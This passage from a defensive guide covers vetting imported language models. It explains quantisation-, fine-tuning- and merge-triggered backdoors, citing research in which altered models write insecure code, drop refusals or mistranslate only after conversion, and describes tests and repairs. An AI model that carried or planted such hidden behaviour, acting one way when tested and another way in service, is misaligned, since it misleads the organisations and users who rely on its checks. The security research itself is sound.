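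Proofs for the largest models are still a proposal. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that they are feasible, but notes that rules based on training compute currently depend on developers' own reports.

Like a build record, even a perfect proof of training can't show that the declared data are free of poisoned examples.

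### Certifying a test result

A collaborator may refuse to share a model's weights while an auditor refuses to reveal a private test. Running the test in an enclave can satisfy both. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that works like this:

1. The enclave starts, and its processor signs a measurement (a digest) of the software it has loaded.
2. The model's owner and the auditor each check that this is the software they agreed on.
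3. The owner sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases the overall score, with a signed statement containing the digests of the model, the test code and the test data.

An importer who later receives the weights can compare their digest with the one in the statement. If the supplier offers only an endpoint, the model must keep running in an enclave that attaches a similar statement to each answer. *Laminator* (2024) proposes using enclaves to back up other model card entries.

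Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. They had to quantise the model to 4 bits, and it scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the 16-bit version on a graphics processor. The certificate applies to the quantised model. The paper's introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the prices the paper reports, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, differ by a factor of about 48. The researchers expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

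Enclaves on graphics processors have since been used to test commercial models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using confidential questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were AVERI, using questions from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, using its own. The test hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the questions and answers from Google. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2 and public data. The new test ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the enclave to keep their questions from the company that operated the machines.

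The parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software around the enclave. The security company Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp system that runs AI models in enclaves and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after measuring its software. An insider could have used those settings to run malicious code, and the measurement would still have looked correct. So whoever checks an enclave's statement should find out what the measurement doesn't cover.

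Zero-knowledge proofs can certify test results without special hardware. In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South and colleagues proposed that a developer publish a fingerprint of the model's weights, run a public test, and prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced the answers. Schnabl and colleagues considered this method orders of magnitude slower than their own.

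Xia and colleagues collected more recent figures for proving a model's output. They warn that the systems used different hardware and settings, so these are only a rough guide:

| System | Model | Reported speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes to process 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second |

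At zkLLM's speed, 500 multiple-choice questions of that length would take more than four and a half days. The Attestable figure, from a company's blog post, is fast enough for ordinary use. If other teams can match it, slowness will no longer be the main objection to these proofs. The importer would still have to check that the proof covers the model being offered, because the systems Xia and colleagues measured convert the weights to a simpler number format before generating the proof.

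Neither method makes the test itself any better at finding hidden triggers.

### What to put in the contract

Most importers will rely on a contract for whatever they can't verify. These terms matter most:

- **What the collaborator guarantees.** The collaborator should guarantee facts within their control, including the file digests, a complete list of earlier models and data sources, the test records, and that they know of no undisclosed triggers. A promise that the model has no backdoor at all goes beyond what anyone can know, although it can still settle who pays if one turns up.
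- **Notice of changes.** The notice period should be long enough for the importer to rerun the private test set. For an endpoint, it should cover changes to precision, the chat template and the system prompt as well as to the weights.
- **Incident reports.** The contract should set a deadline that runs from when the collaborator discovers a problem, not from when they confirm that it did any harm. Reportable problems include a stolen signing key, a break-in on the training system, poisoned data and a flaw in a parent model.
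- **The right to test.** This should include deliberate attempts to break the model's safeguards, which standard terms of use may forbid. It should also let the importer bring in an auditor and report serious findings to regulators and affected customers.
- **Keeping the evidence.** The collaborator should keep the data, code, logs and checkpoints for as long as the importer uses the model. Otherwise, someone may delete the 420 GB of checkpoints to save space before anyone has a reason to examine them.

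The same duties need to apply to any subcontractors the collaborator uses. The collaborator's guarantee about training data gives little assurance if a labelling company supplied the data and promised nothing.

### Information duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some suppliers must provide information even if the contract doesn't mention it. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to give companies that build these models into their own AI systems enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the model's architecture and number of weights, its licence, its input and output limits, and the type and origin of its training data.

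According to Record of Record, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. They still have to publish a summary of the training data. An importer who downloads an open model may therefore have no right to documentation that a paying customer of a closed model would receive.

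Article 25 of the EU AI Act applies when the importer builds a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants. The importer and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the importer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments now in force have delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. The date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, according to datenrecht.ch. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

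Neither article gives the importer a right to checkpoints, complete training data or a rerun of the training. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and a collaborator's small model for a single task will probably fall outside it. An importer who wants that evidence has to negotiate for it, preferably before signing the contract.

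## Rechecking after quantisation, fine-tuning or merging

A benchmark score or a clean backdoor scan applies only to the exact weights tested, and most importers run different weights. They quantise the model to fit their hardware, fine-tune it on their own data, combine it with an adapter, or download someone else's GGUF conversion. Any of these changes can weaken a sound model's safety training. Researchers have also built models that behave well until the user makes one of these changes.

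### How rounding can hide harmful behaviour

An 8-bit format with steps of 0.01 stores every weight between 0.415 and 0.425 as the integer 42. Changing a weight from 0.4237 to 0.4160 therefore alters the full-precision model but leaves the 8-bit copy unchanged. A 4-bit format has 16 values for the same range, so each interval is about 17 times as wide.

Moving one weight within its rounding interval hardly affects a model's behaviour, but moving billions of them can change it substantially. An attacker can train a model to misbehave, then retrain it to behave well while keeping every weight within its interval. The published full-precision model is harmless, but quantising it brings back the harmful behaviour. The attacker doesn't need access to the importer's computer or quantisation program.

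*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described this threat before large language models were in common use. Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated it on language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Their altered version of StarCoder-3b, a programming model, wrote secure code in 82.6 percent of test cases at full precision, but in only 2.8 percent after 8-bit quantisation. The original model scored 70.5 percent at full precision, so an importer who compared the security of the two models at full precision would have chosen the altered one.

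That attack covered only simple formats, which users' own software often applies as it loads a model. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended it to nine widely used GGUF formats. For each of three behaviours, they made a version of Llama-3.1-8B that misbehaved in all nine:

| Behaviour | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, nine GGUF formats |
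| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes secure code | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3 to 44.4% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1 to 31.7% |
| Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9 to 85.9% |

Researchers altered four small chat models to drop their safeguards when quantised. The altered models complied with at most 14.7 percent of harmful requests at full precision, but with 75 to 94 percent in a common 4-bit format.

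Converting the original weights in-house protects an importer from a dishonest converter, but it doesn't help here, because an honest conversion itself brings out the behaviour. Choosing a more sophisticated format doesn't help much either. *Widening the Gap* (2026) reports high success rates against AWQ, GPTQ and another group of GGUF formats that earlier attacks had failed to compromise. In *AGENTQ* (2026), which attacked tool-using AI agents, the planted behaviour appeared at least 76 percent of the time in each of the 18 combinations of model and task.

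The importer has to test the model in the exact format that will run, not just one with the same number of bits. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, altered English-to-Ukrainian translation models so that quantisation made them swap "friendly" and "hostile". One model, prepared for 8-bit use, swapped 84 percent of these terms in that format, 46 percent in one 4-bit format and only 5 percent in two others. The researchers used artificial military messages. Their altered models also translated somewhat worse at full precision, so a strict quality test might have caught them.

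### Losses without an attacker

All of these attacks are research demonstrations. An importer is probably more likely to encounter ordinary damage from quantisation, which can make a model less safe even when its answers still look good.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine quantised versions, a standard measure of answer quality fell by less than 2 percentage points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Refusals fell most in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Someone who tested safety only if the quality looked poor would have approved that version.

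The results varied a lot by format. The last column counts the versions that failed Kadadekar's overall safety review:

| Format | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell sharply | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1, plus 1 borderline | 3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

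These figures come from only five or six versions per format, graded by language models, so they can't support a general ranking of AWQ and GPTQ. They are still a good reason to test any model in those formats. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every quantisation method it tried reduced safety, and that fewer bits reduced it more, so even the 5-bit GGUF versions need a check. It also notes that quantisation changes the weights more than light fine-tuning does.

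Accuracy and safety can also decline separately. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), 4-bit versions lost up to 23 percent on HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical questions, and up to 28 percent on a medical safety test. The model that best kept its accuracy on one multiple-choice test lost the most on safety. Quantisation may even undo training meant to make a model forget sensitive information. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that it restored up to 83 percent of that information.

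### Comparing answers before and after

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, propose a test that can detect both planted behaviour and ordinary damage. The importer gives the same labelled cases to the model before and after quantisation, with the same prompts and no randomness. For each group of cases, such as messages that a filter should block, the importer calculates:

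H = (cases right before and wrong after) / (all cases in the group)

Suppose a filter blocks 56 of 60 unsafe messages before quantisation. Afterwards it misses nine of those 56 but blocks three that it had missed before. Its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, from 56 right to 50, but H is 9/60, or 15 percent, because H counts only new errors and so unrelated improvements can't hide them. If the importer set a limit of 12.5 percent on H in advance, the filter fails.

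Researchers altered adapters to misbehave only when the user quantised the base model. One was a content filter for Llama-3.1-8B. At full precision, it wrongly passed 7.3 percent of messages about a banned subject, the same as the unaltered filter. When the base model was quantised by each of five methods, the altered filter passed 48 to 94 percent, while the unaltered one never passed more than 10 percent. The base model was genuine throughout. The altered adapter's overall weight statistics were almost the same as the original's, so checking them would not have revealed the alteration.

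The comparison caught the altered adapters in at least 99 percent of trials across three tasks, and wrongly rejected the unaltered ones in at most 4 percent. However, for two of the tasks the researchers set the limit at 50 percent of a group. One of their adapters misdirected only 33 percent of the targeted requests under an unfamiliar quantisation setting, so it would probably have passed. A lower limit would catch more attacks but reject more sound models. The test also needs cases from the affected group, and it won't detect behaviour that requires both a secret phrase and quantisation.

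Importers can sometimes repair a model that fails by adding a little random noise to its weights before quantisation, which moves many of them out of the intervals the attack depends on. In 2024 experiments by Egashira and colleagues, this raised the secure-code rate of an altered 8-bit model from 18.5 to 97.5 percent with little loss of capability. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to write code. The right amount differs between models and is hard to choose without knowing what the attack does.

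*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) avoids this guesswork by giving each component of the quantised model and its full-precision counterpart the same input, measuring the difference in output, and adding a correction. The full version of the method cut an altered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with harmful requests from at least 85 percent to about 1 percent or less under three attacks. It also worked against the attack from *Widening the Gap*, where earlier defences largely failed. Because the method restores the full-precision model's behaviour, it can't repair a model that was already harmful at full precision.

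### What fine-tuning removes and what it brings out

Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposes it as a defence using a small dataset, but safety training failed to remove the backdoors in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*. Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it may have little effect on how the model responds to the trigger.

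Fine-tuning works better when the examples cover the corrupted decision. Li and colleagues retrained their altered adapters on the quantised base with up to 256 correctly labelled examples per task, which cut the attacks' average success rates from 75–99 percent to below 6 percent. But an importer who doesn't know what an attacker has changed can't be sure of having the right examples. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) runs a harder test of persistence by fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean examples of the original task, then on programming and mathematics. This resembles what happens when several teams adapt a model in turn.

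Fine-tuning can also activate harmful behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, altered models by simulating a user's later fine-tuning while they trained them. They didn't need to know which data the user would choose. This table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets:

| User's fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | Altered model |
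| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Nobody had tampered with the model in the "ordinary model" column, yet fine-tuning it on harmless programming examples made it almost ten times as likely to comply. An importer who sees compliance rise from 4 to 40 percent after fine-tuning therefore can't conclude that the publisher planted anything, but the model is still unsafe.

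The attack has limits. In a separate experiment, a 1-billion-weight model altered to insert advertising did so in 44 percent of answers after full fine-tuning on medical questions, but in only 9 percent when the user trained an adapter instead. Changing the learning rate or the training algorithm sometimes almost eliminated the effect. The altered model in the table also scored 12 points lower than the original on a mathematics test. The largest model tested had 3 billion weights. Larger models might be harder to alter this way, or an attacker with more computing power might get better results.

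The planted behaviour usually appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run followed by a safety test can reveal it before the importer pays for the full training. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest quantising the model or adding noise as a cheaper way to trigger the behaviour.

### Adapters and merged models

An adapter adds a change to many of the weights in its base model. If a base weight is 0.40, a mathematics adapter adds 0.03 and a programming adapter subtracts 0.01, using both gives 0.42. If the programming adapter contains a backdoor, the sum includes its harmful changes along with the useful ones. Some methods average the changes instead, which would give 0.41. Averaging weakens each adapter's contribution but may not remove a backdoor, especially if the attacker has prepared for it.

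*LoRATK* (2024) merged a clean mathematics adapter with a backdoored programming adapter. The attacker's chosen content appeared in 55 percent of the merged model's outputs, and never when both adapters were clean. People also merge whole fine-tuned models to combine their skills. *BadMerging* (2024) found that one malicious model could compromise the merged model, even though the attacker didn't know how the victim would merge them. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to large language models. The merged models inherited the backdoor and still performed well on their ordinary tasks, including when the attacker's model was merged with real models that people use.

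Simple changes to a suspect adapter give mixed results. Li and colleagues tried these on adapters that misbehave after quantisation, averaging over five quantisation methods:

| Treatment | Content filter | Financial text | Choosing a tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 99% | 94% |
| Remove the smallest 30% of adapter weights | 68% | 99% | 93% |
| Halve the adapter's strength | 10% | 30% | 0.2% |

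Halving the adapter's strength worked well against the attack for two tasks, but it badly damaged ordinary performance on the financial one. Merging the adapters into the base before quantising reduced the attack's average success rates to 54, 43 and 63 percent. The effect depended heavily on the quantisation method. For tool choice, the attack succeeded 1.6 percent of the time with one method and 98.4 percent with another.

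An importer who merges several parts can rebuild the model with each part left out in turn. If a fault disappears when one adapter is missing, that adapter is the first one to check. With three adapters, this takes only three extra merges. The importer also has to test the complete model, because some faults could appear only when two parts are combined.

### Testing the final file

1. Start from the original full-precision weights, and convert them in-house if possible. Keep a record of the program version, settings, any calibration data, and the digests of the files before and after. If someone else made the conversion, ask for the same record.
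2. Decide how the parts will run together before testing. Loading an adapter beside a quantised base gives a different model from merging the two and then quantising the result.
3. Save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts before each change. Include the importer's own tasks, harmful requests, and harmless requests on similar subjects.
4. Run the same prompts on the final file, using the inference engine, chat template and settings that will be used in service. Compare the answers case by case.
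5. Repeat the private test set and any backdoor scan that supports the format. For a GGUF file, check the template and look for extra bytes again, because whoever converted the model could have added either.
6. Record the test results with the final file's digest. Some programs quantise a model each time they load it, which leaves no final file. In that case, record the program version and quantisation settings, and test the loaded model.
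7. Repeat the tests after any further change, including a switch to another format with the same number of bits.

If a model is changed several times, testing it after each change makes a fault easier to trace. An importer who fine-tunes a model and then quantises it should save answers from the original, the fine-tuned model and the final file. If refusals drop only in the final file, a different quantisation format may solve the problem without more training. Importers whose machines can't run the full-precision model can rent a larger machine for the comparison.

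## Deciding whether to admit the model, and withdrawing it later

The checks usually leave an importer with some clear passes, some fixable faults, and some questions that nobody can settle. How much doubt is acceptable depends mainly on what the model will be able to access. A backdoor in a model that suggests names for cats can do little harm, but the same backdoor in an agent that makes payments could lose a lot of money.

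### Three tiers

A simple scheme sorts models by their access. Each tier includes all the checks of the one above it in the table.

| The model can reach | Checks to require |
| --- | --- |
| No confidential data | The developer's own link to the repo, a pinned commit, recorded digests, safetensors or a GGUF file without extra bytes, a review of the code, settings and template, the licence, and a short trial |
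| Confidential data | A signature or digests from a separate channel, a test of the declared parent, a private test set run on the final file, and a search for backdoors. A collaborator also supplies the training data or a way to search it |
| Tools and credentials | Tests with malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents, an audit for hidden tendencies, a trial with dummy accounts, and checkpoints or a repeat of the fine-tuning if a collaborator can provide them |

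An anonymous upload should probably never get tools or credentials, because nobody can answer questions about its training.

The scheme doesn't account for harm from the model's answers. A model with no access to patient records can still give a nurse the wrong dose. If people will act on the answers in ways that are hard to reverse, the model needs to be tested on the private test set, regardless of what it can access.

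Some findings should end the process in any tier:

- The supposed publisher says that the model isn't theirs.
- A file contains code that steals data, or hides another program.
- A phrase reliably makes the model misbehave. This is final for that version, though the publisher can retrain the model and submit it again.
- The licence of the model or one of its ancestors forbids the intended use.

A scanner alarm isn't on the list of reasons to reject a model, because most alarms are false. Pickle format, a missing signature and a model card with little detail aren't on it either, because they can be fixed. If a question stays open, such as which parent model it came from, the importer can admit the model to a lower tier.

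### Containment

Containment limits the damage from anything the checks missed. The model should first run on an isolated machine with no credentials and no outbound network access, even to the hub. After approval, the importer copies the files to an internal mirror, and other machines load the model only from there. The importer should scan the files on arrival. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), Hugging Face checks only files under 2 GB for viruses. Weight files are often larger.

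| Measure | Harm it can stop | Harm that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated first run | Code that runs on loading steals passwords or spreads to other machines | Code that waits for a later date or a network connection |
| Internal mirror | An intruder or a new account owner replaces the model | Faults in the approved copy, including those the publisher has since fixed |
| No outbound network access in service | Hidden code sends data out or downloads more malware | Confidential details in an answer that a user passes on |
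| Limited permissions for tools | An agent reads, pays or deletes things outside its task | Mistakes within the task, such as a refund to the wrong customer |
| Logging of inputs, answers and tool calls | None directly, but staff can trace which decisions the model affected | Theft of the logs, which contain confidential data |

Permissions have to fit the particular risk. In the experiment where a shopping agent sent a customer's card details to the researchers' server, restricting the agent to a list of approved servers would have blocked the transfer, but a spending limit would not.

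None of these measures stops a person from acting on a wrong or biased answer. Suppose a model sends too many honest claims from one district to an insurer's fraud team. No data leaks and no tool exceeds its permissions, so nothing triggers an alert. To find the problem, the insurer could have staff decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the model's answers, then compare error rates between districts.

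Such a sample is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If staff recheck 2 percent of claims and a backdoor misdirects 50 claims in a year, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

With five misdirected claims, it is only 10 percent. The reviewer might also take a single misdirected claim for an ordinary mistake.

### A worked case: sorting insurance claims

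In this invented case, an insurer hires a contractor to fine-tune a language model that sorts claims into four queues: pay quickly, ask for documents, send to a specialist, or investigate for fraud. The contractor delivers a 9-billion-weight model as 18 GB of pickle files. The files are unsigned, and the claimed accuracy in the model card is 85 percent.

The model will read confidential claims but use no tools, so it belongs in the middle tier. Before testing, the insurer sets two pass marks. The model must put at least 80 percent of claims in the right queue and send no more than 5 percent of injury claims for quick payment by mistake. The hours below are illustrative.

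| Gate | Finding | Remedy | Staff hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | A known contact confirms the delivery by phone, but the contract doesn't require notice of changes | The contractor signs an amendment | 2 |
| Files | No signature and no digests | The contractor reads out a single digest of the file list, which matches | 1 |
| Opening | Pickle format | The contractor exports the weights as safetensors and confirms the new digests by phone | 3 |
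| Code and template | No Python files, but one sentence in the template isn't in the parent's | The contractor explains that it lists the four queues | 3 |
| Lineage | The weights match the declared parent, whose licence requires a notice | The insurer adds the notice | 4 |
| Accuracy | 83 percent of 400 private cases are right, but 9 of the 60 injury claims (15 percent) wrongly go to quick payment | Staff will sort all injury claims | 36 |
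| Hidden behaviour | A backdoor scan finds nothing, but a search of the training data turns up a suspicious phrase | The contractor changes the data and retrains the model | 12 |
| Retrained model | The phrase no longer works, and 279 of the 340 other cases (82 percent) are right | None needed | 8 |
| Final file | After conversion to 8 bits, 3 of 90 cases in the worst-affected queue go from right to wrong | None needed, because the insurer had set a limit of 5 percent | 5 |
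| Decision | Admit with restrictions | The insurer writes the record | 2 |

The suspicious phrase is "partner garage". The training data include many claims from a repair network that had agreed its prices in advance, and staff had nearly always paid these quickly, so the model learned the phrase as a shortcut. When the insurer adds it to 50 ordinary claims, the model moves 31 of them to the quick-payment queue. Nobody planted the phrase, but any claimant who discovered it could exploit it. The insurer finds it by listing phrases that are common in one queue and rare in the others, which it can do only because the contractor shared the training data.

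The work takes 76 hours. At $100 an hour, plus $4 an hour for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor, it costs $7,800, not counting the contractor's time. The accuracy test takes nearly half the hours, mostly because two experts have to label 400 claims independently.

The final record lists the digests of the safetensors and 8-bit files, the parent's commit, the prompt, the template and the inference engine's version. It permits the model to sort motor and property claims, without tools or outbound network access. The head of claims is responsible for the model and will review the approval after a year. If the insurer withdraws the model, staff will sort the claims by hand. The record also states the residual risks:

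- The model puts about 18 in every 100 claims in the wrong queue. With only 340 cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 78 to 86 percent. That range includes the contractor's 85 percent, but also values below the pass mark.
- A trigger may remain that neither the scan nor the data search could find.
- Nobody has checked how the parent's developer trained it.
- The test set contains too few claims from people writing in a second language to show whether the model treats them fairly.

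### Who watches for problems

One named person, with a deputy, should follow the publisher's notices, the repositories of the model and any parent models, and security notices for the software that runs the model. Release notes are worth reading too, because official records can lag well behind a fix, as happened with the Transformers flaw that Pluto Security found.

When a warning arrives, the organisation has to find every copy of the model. Hugging Face's cache and Ollama store large files under names that contain their SHA-256 digests, so a search of file names will find many copies quickly. To find copies in other folders, container images and backups, a program has to compute the files' digests.

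Searching for an exact digest won't find a converted, merged or further fine-tuned copy. If the insurer searched for the digests of the contractor's safetensors files, it would miss the 8-bit file that is in use. The register of approved models therefore needs to list every file made from each original.

### A malicious file that outlived its takedown

Removing a malicious model from one platform can leave copies available on another. Düzgün reported malicious GGUF models in November 2026, and by 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. On the same day, Cornelißen found that Ollama was still offering timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber, whose page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen requested only the model's manifest, not the weights, and found that the SHA-256 digest matched that of one of the malicious files from Hugging Face.

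The Ollama copy had a different name from any of the Hugging Face repos, so someone searching Ollama for the reported names could have missed it. ThreatRoundup included the copy in a list for defenders on 2 December, but it may not have still been available then.

Disabling a repo also leaves existing downloads in place. Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, advised readers to check which models were on their own computers. Searching only for the latest file's digest may miss earlier downloads of the two Mir2k models, because the files' digests changed when Mir2k changed the templates. Those earlier downloads contain the same hidden program, so it is safer to search for repo names and old commits as well.

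### Withdrawing a model

For an ordinary fault, such as a broken template, the organisation can go back to the previous approved version. It needs that version's template, prompt, settings and engine as well as its weights, and should practise the switch before an emergency. It also has to check the older version for the same fault, which is likely to be there if it came from a parent model that both versions share.

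A malicious model needs a more careful response, which draws partly on Cornelißen's advice:

1. Block the model's digests on the internal mirror, stop using it everywhere, and tell the security team.
2. Keep the files until somebody has decided whether they are needed as evidence.
3. Disconnect any machine that may have run malicious code. Leave suspicious processes for the security team, because ending one can do damage. The Mir2k program, for example, marks itself as critical to the system, so stopping it crashes Windows.
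4. Change passwords and access keys from a clean device, and end active sessions.
5. Reinstall infected machines after preserving the evidence.
6. Use the logs to find decisions that the model may have affected, and review them.
7. Tell the supplier and anyone who received a copy, and find out quickly whether data protection law requires a report to the authorities.

A search that finds no traces of an attack doesn't prove that nothing happened.

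A model's repository may disappear because its owner renamed or deleted it, or because the hub removed it for malware. An organisation with an internal copy can keep using it while it asks the publisher and the hub why the repository disappeared. If the hub removed the repository for malware, or the model has access to credentials, the organisation should suspend the model until it has an answer. It shouldn't download a replacement from a stranger's copy, or from the old address if that reappears, because someone else may have registered the name. Before an old copy returns to long-term use, someone must also take over fixing its faults.

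### Where official guidance differs

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. A summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on testing models' performance and quarantining outside data. The full guidance, available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends keeping a registry of approved model versions and running new tests before each update. It warns that comparing a model's answers with reference data is useless if someone has tampered with that data. The insurer should therefore protect its 400 labelled claims as carefully as the model.

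The agencies set no tiers and leave each organisation to decide its own priorities. They advise quarantining data on isolated systems, which makes just as much sense for models.

More caution is needed with their suggestion that pruning (removing some of a model's weights), compression and fine-tuning can disrupt some malicious changes. That may be true of malware stored in the weights, but in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues and by Gloaguen and colleagues, quantisation and fine-tuning activated dormant harmful behaviour. An importer who uses these methods as a precaution has to test the model again afterwards.

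NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 instead ranks security goals from priority 1 (highest) to 3. For securing AI systems, it gives priority 1 to monitoring suppliers throughout the relationship, and priority 2 to investigating them beforehand, including them in incident plans and keeping an inventory of software. Planning for the end of the relationship has priority 3, which seems too low for downloaded models because they can stay in use for years after the supplier has gone. The draft also calls for a person to be responsible for an AI system's actions, as the head of claims is in the worked case.

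These priorities apply to an organisation's security goals, so they don't show which checks each model needs. The closest thing to a system of tiers is a recommendation to rank the models used in cyber defence by the harm they could do if compromised.

NIST has not yet finished its more specific instructions. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a NIST project to adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. The project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". So far the project page offers only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline, released in January (NIST, 2026), covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI and is probably the part closest to the insurer's case.

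For models with tools, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft NIST catalogue of attacks and defences, will be more relevant. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), it focuses on attacks on AI agents. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December.

CoSAI focuses on signatures and rules that an importer can enforce automatically, such as a ban on pickle files. Its three maturity levels are based on the available evidence. At the first, the publisher signs the files. At the second, signatures also link a model to the earlier models and other components it depends on. At the third, signed records describe how the publisher made the model, and software checks them against the importer's policy. These levels can't replace tiers based on access, because a harmless toy model could reach the third level while a model with access to payments stayed at the first. CoSAI also excludes bias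 and safety, while the Australian guidance recommends looking for publishers who disclose their tests of both.

### The cost objection and curated models

A three-person team may reasonably object that it can't spend $7,800 checking one model. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report*, from a US nonprofit that does research for the government, supports part of this objection. It observes that training a large language model costs so much that most organisations will run someone else's, with "little or no method of determining the risks". Plexal and GCSCC (2026), a British innovation company and a research centre at Oxford, also found that relying on outside models and services makes it hard to trace where components came from.

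The objection is strongest for backdoor searches and training evidence, which take skill and may still be inconclusive, and much weaker for the basic checks. Following the developer's link, pinning a commit, refusing pickle files and comparing the template with the original might take an hour or two, and would have exposed the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter and many of the other attacks on Hugging Face. A small team can do these checks and then keep the model away from confidential data.

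The alternative is to buy a model from a curated catalogue, whose operator chooses and checks the models. This mainly saves the work of checking identity and files. Nvidia, for example, signs its NGC models. If a catalogue did all the work up to and including the lineage gate in the insurance case, it would save 13 of the 76 hours, or $1,300. If it also did a good search for hidden behaviour, the saving would be 25 hours, or $2,500.

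The insurer would still have to test any purchased model on its own claims, and that was the largest cost. A general model from a catalogue might also sort claims less accurately than one fine-tuned for the job. All of a catalogue's customers depend on the same operator, so one mistake can affect them all. Google's check mark appeared on models whose original accounts no longer existed, which shows why customers should know what a label covers before trusting it. Before paying, a customer should ask which checks the operator did, on which exact files, and whether it will notify customers when it withdraws a model.

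Small organisations could also share the work of testing models. CoSAI's approach lets a third party sign its own claims about a model, so a trade association could test a popular model once and publish the results with the file's digest. Its members could then use the results for any file with that digest, though they would still have to decide whether to trust the association's tests.

For routine work, a small team is often best off choosing a curated model and spending the time it saves on a private test set. If the team can't carry out the checks for the highest tier, it shouldn't give the model credentials.
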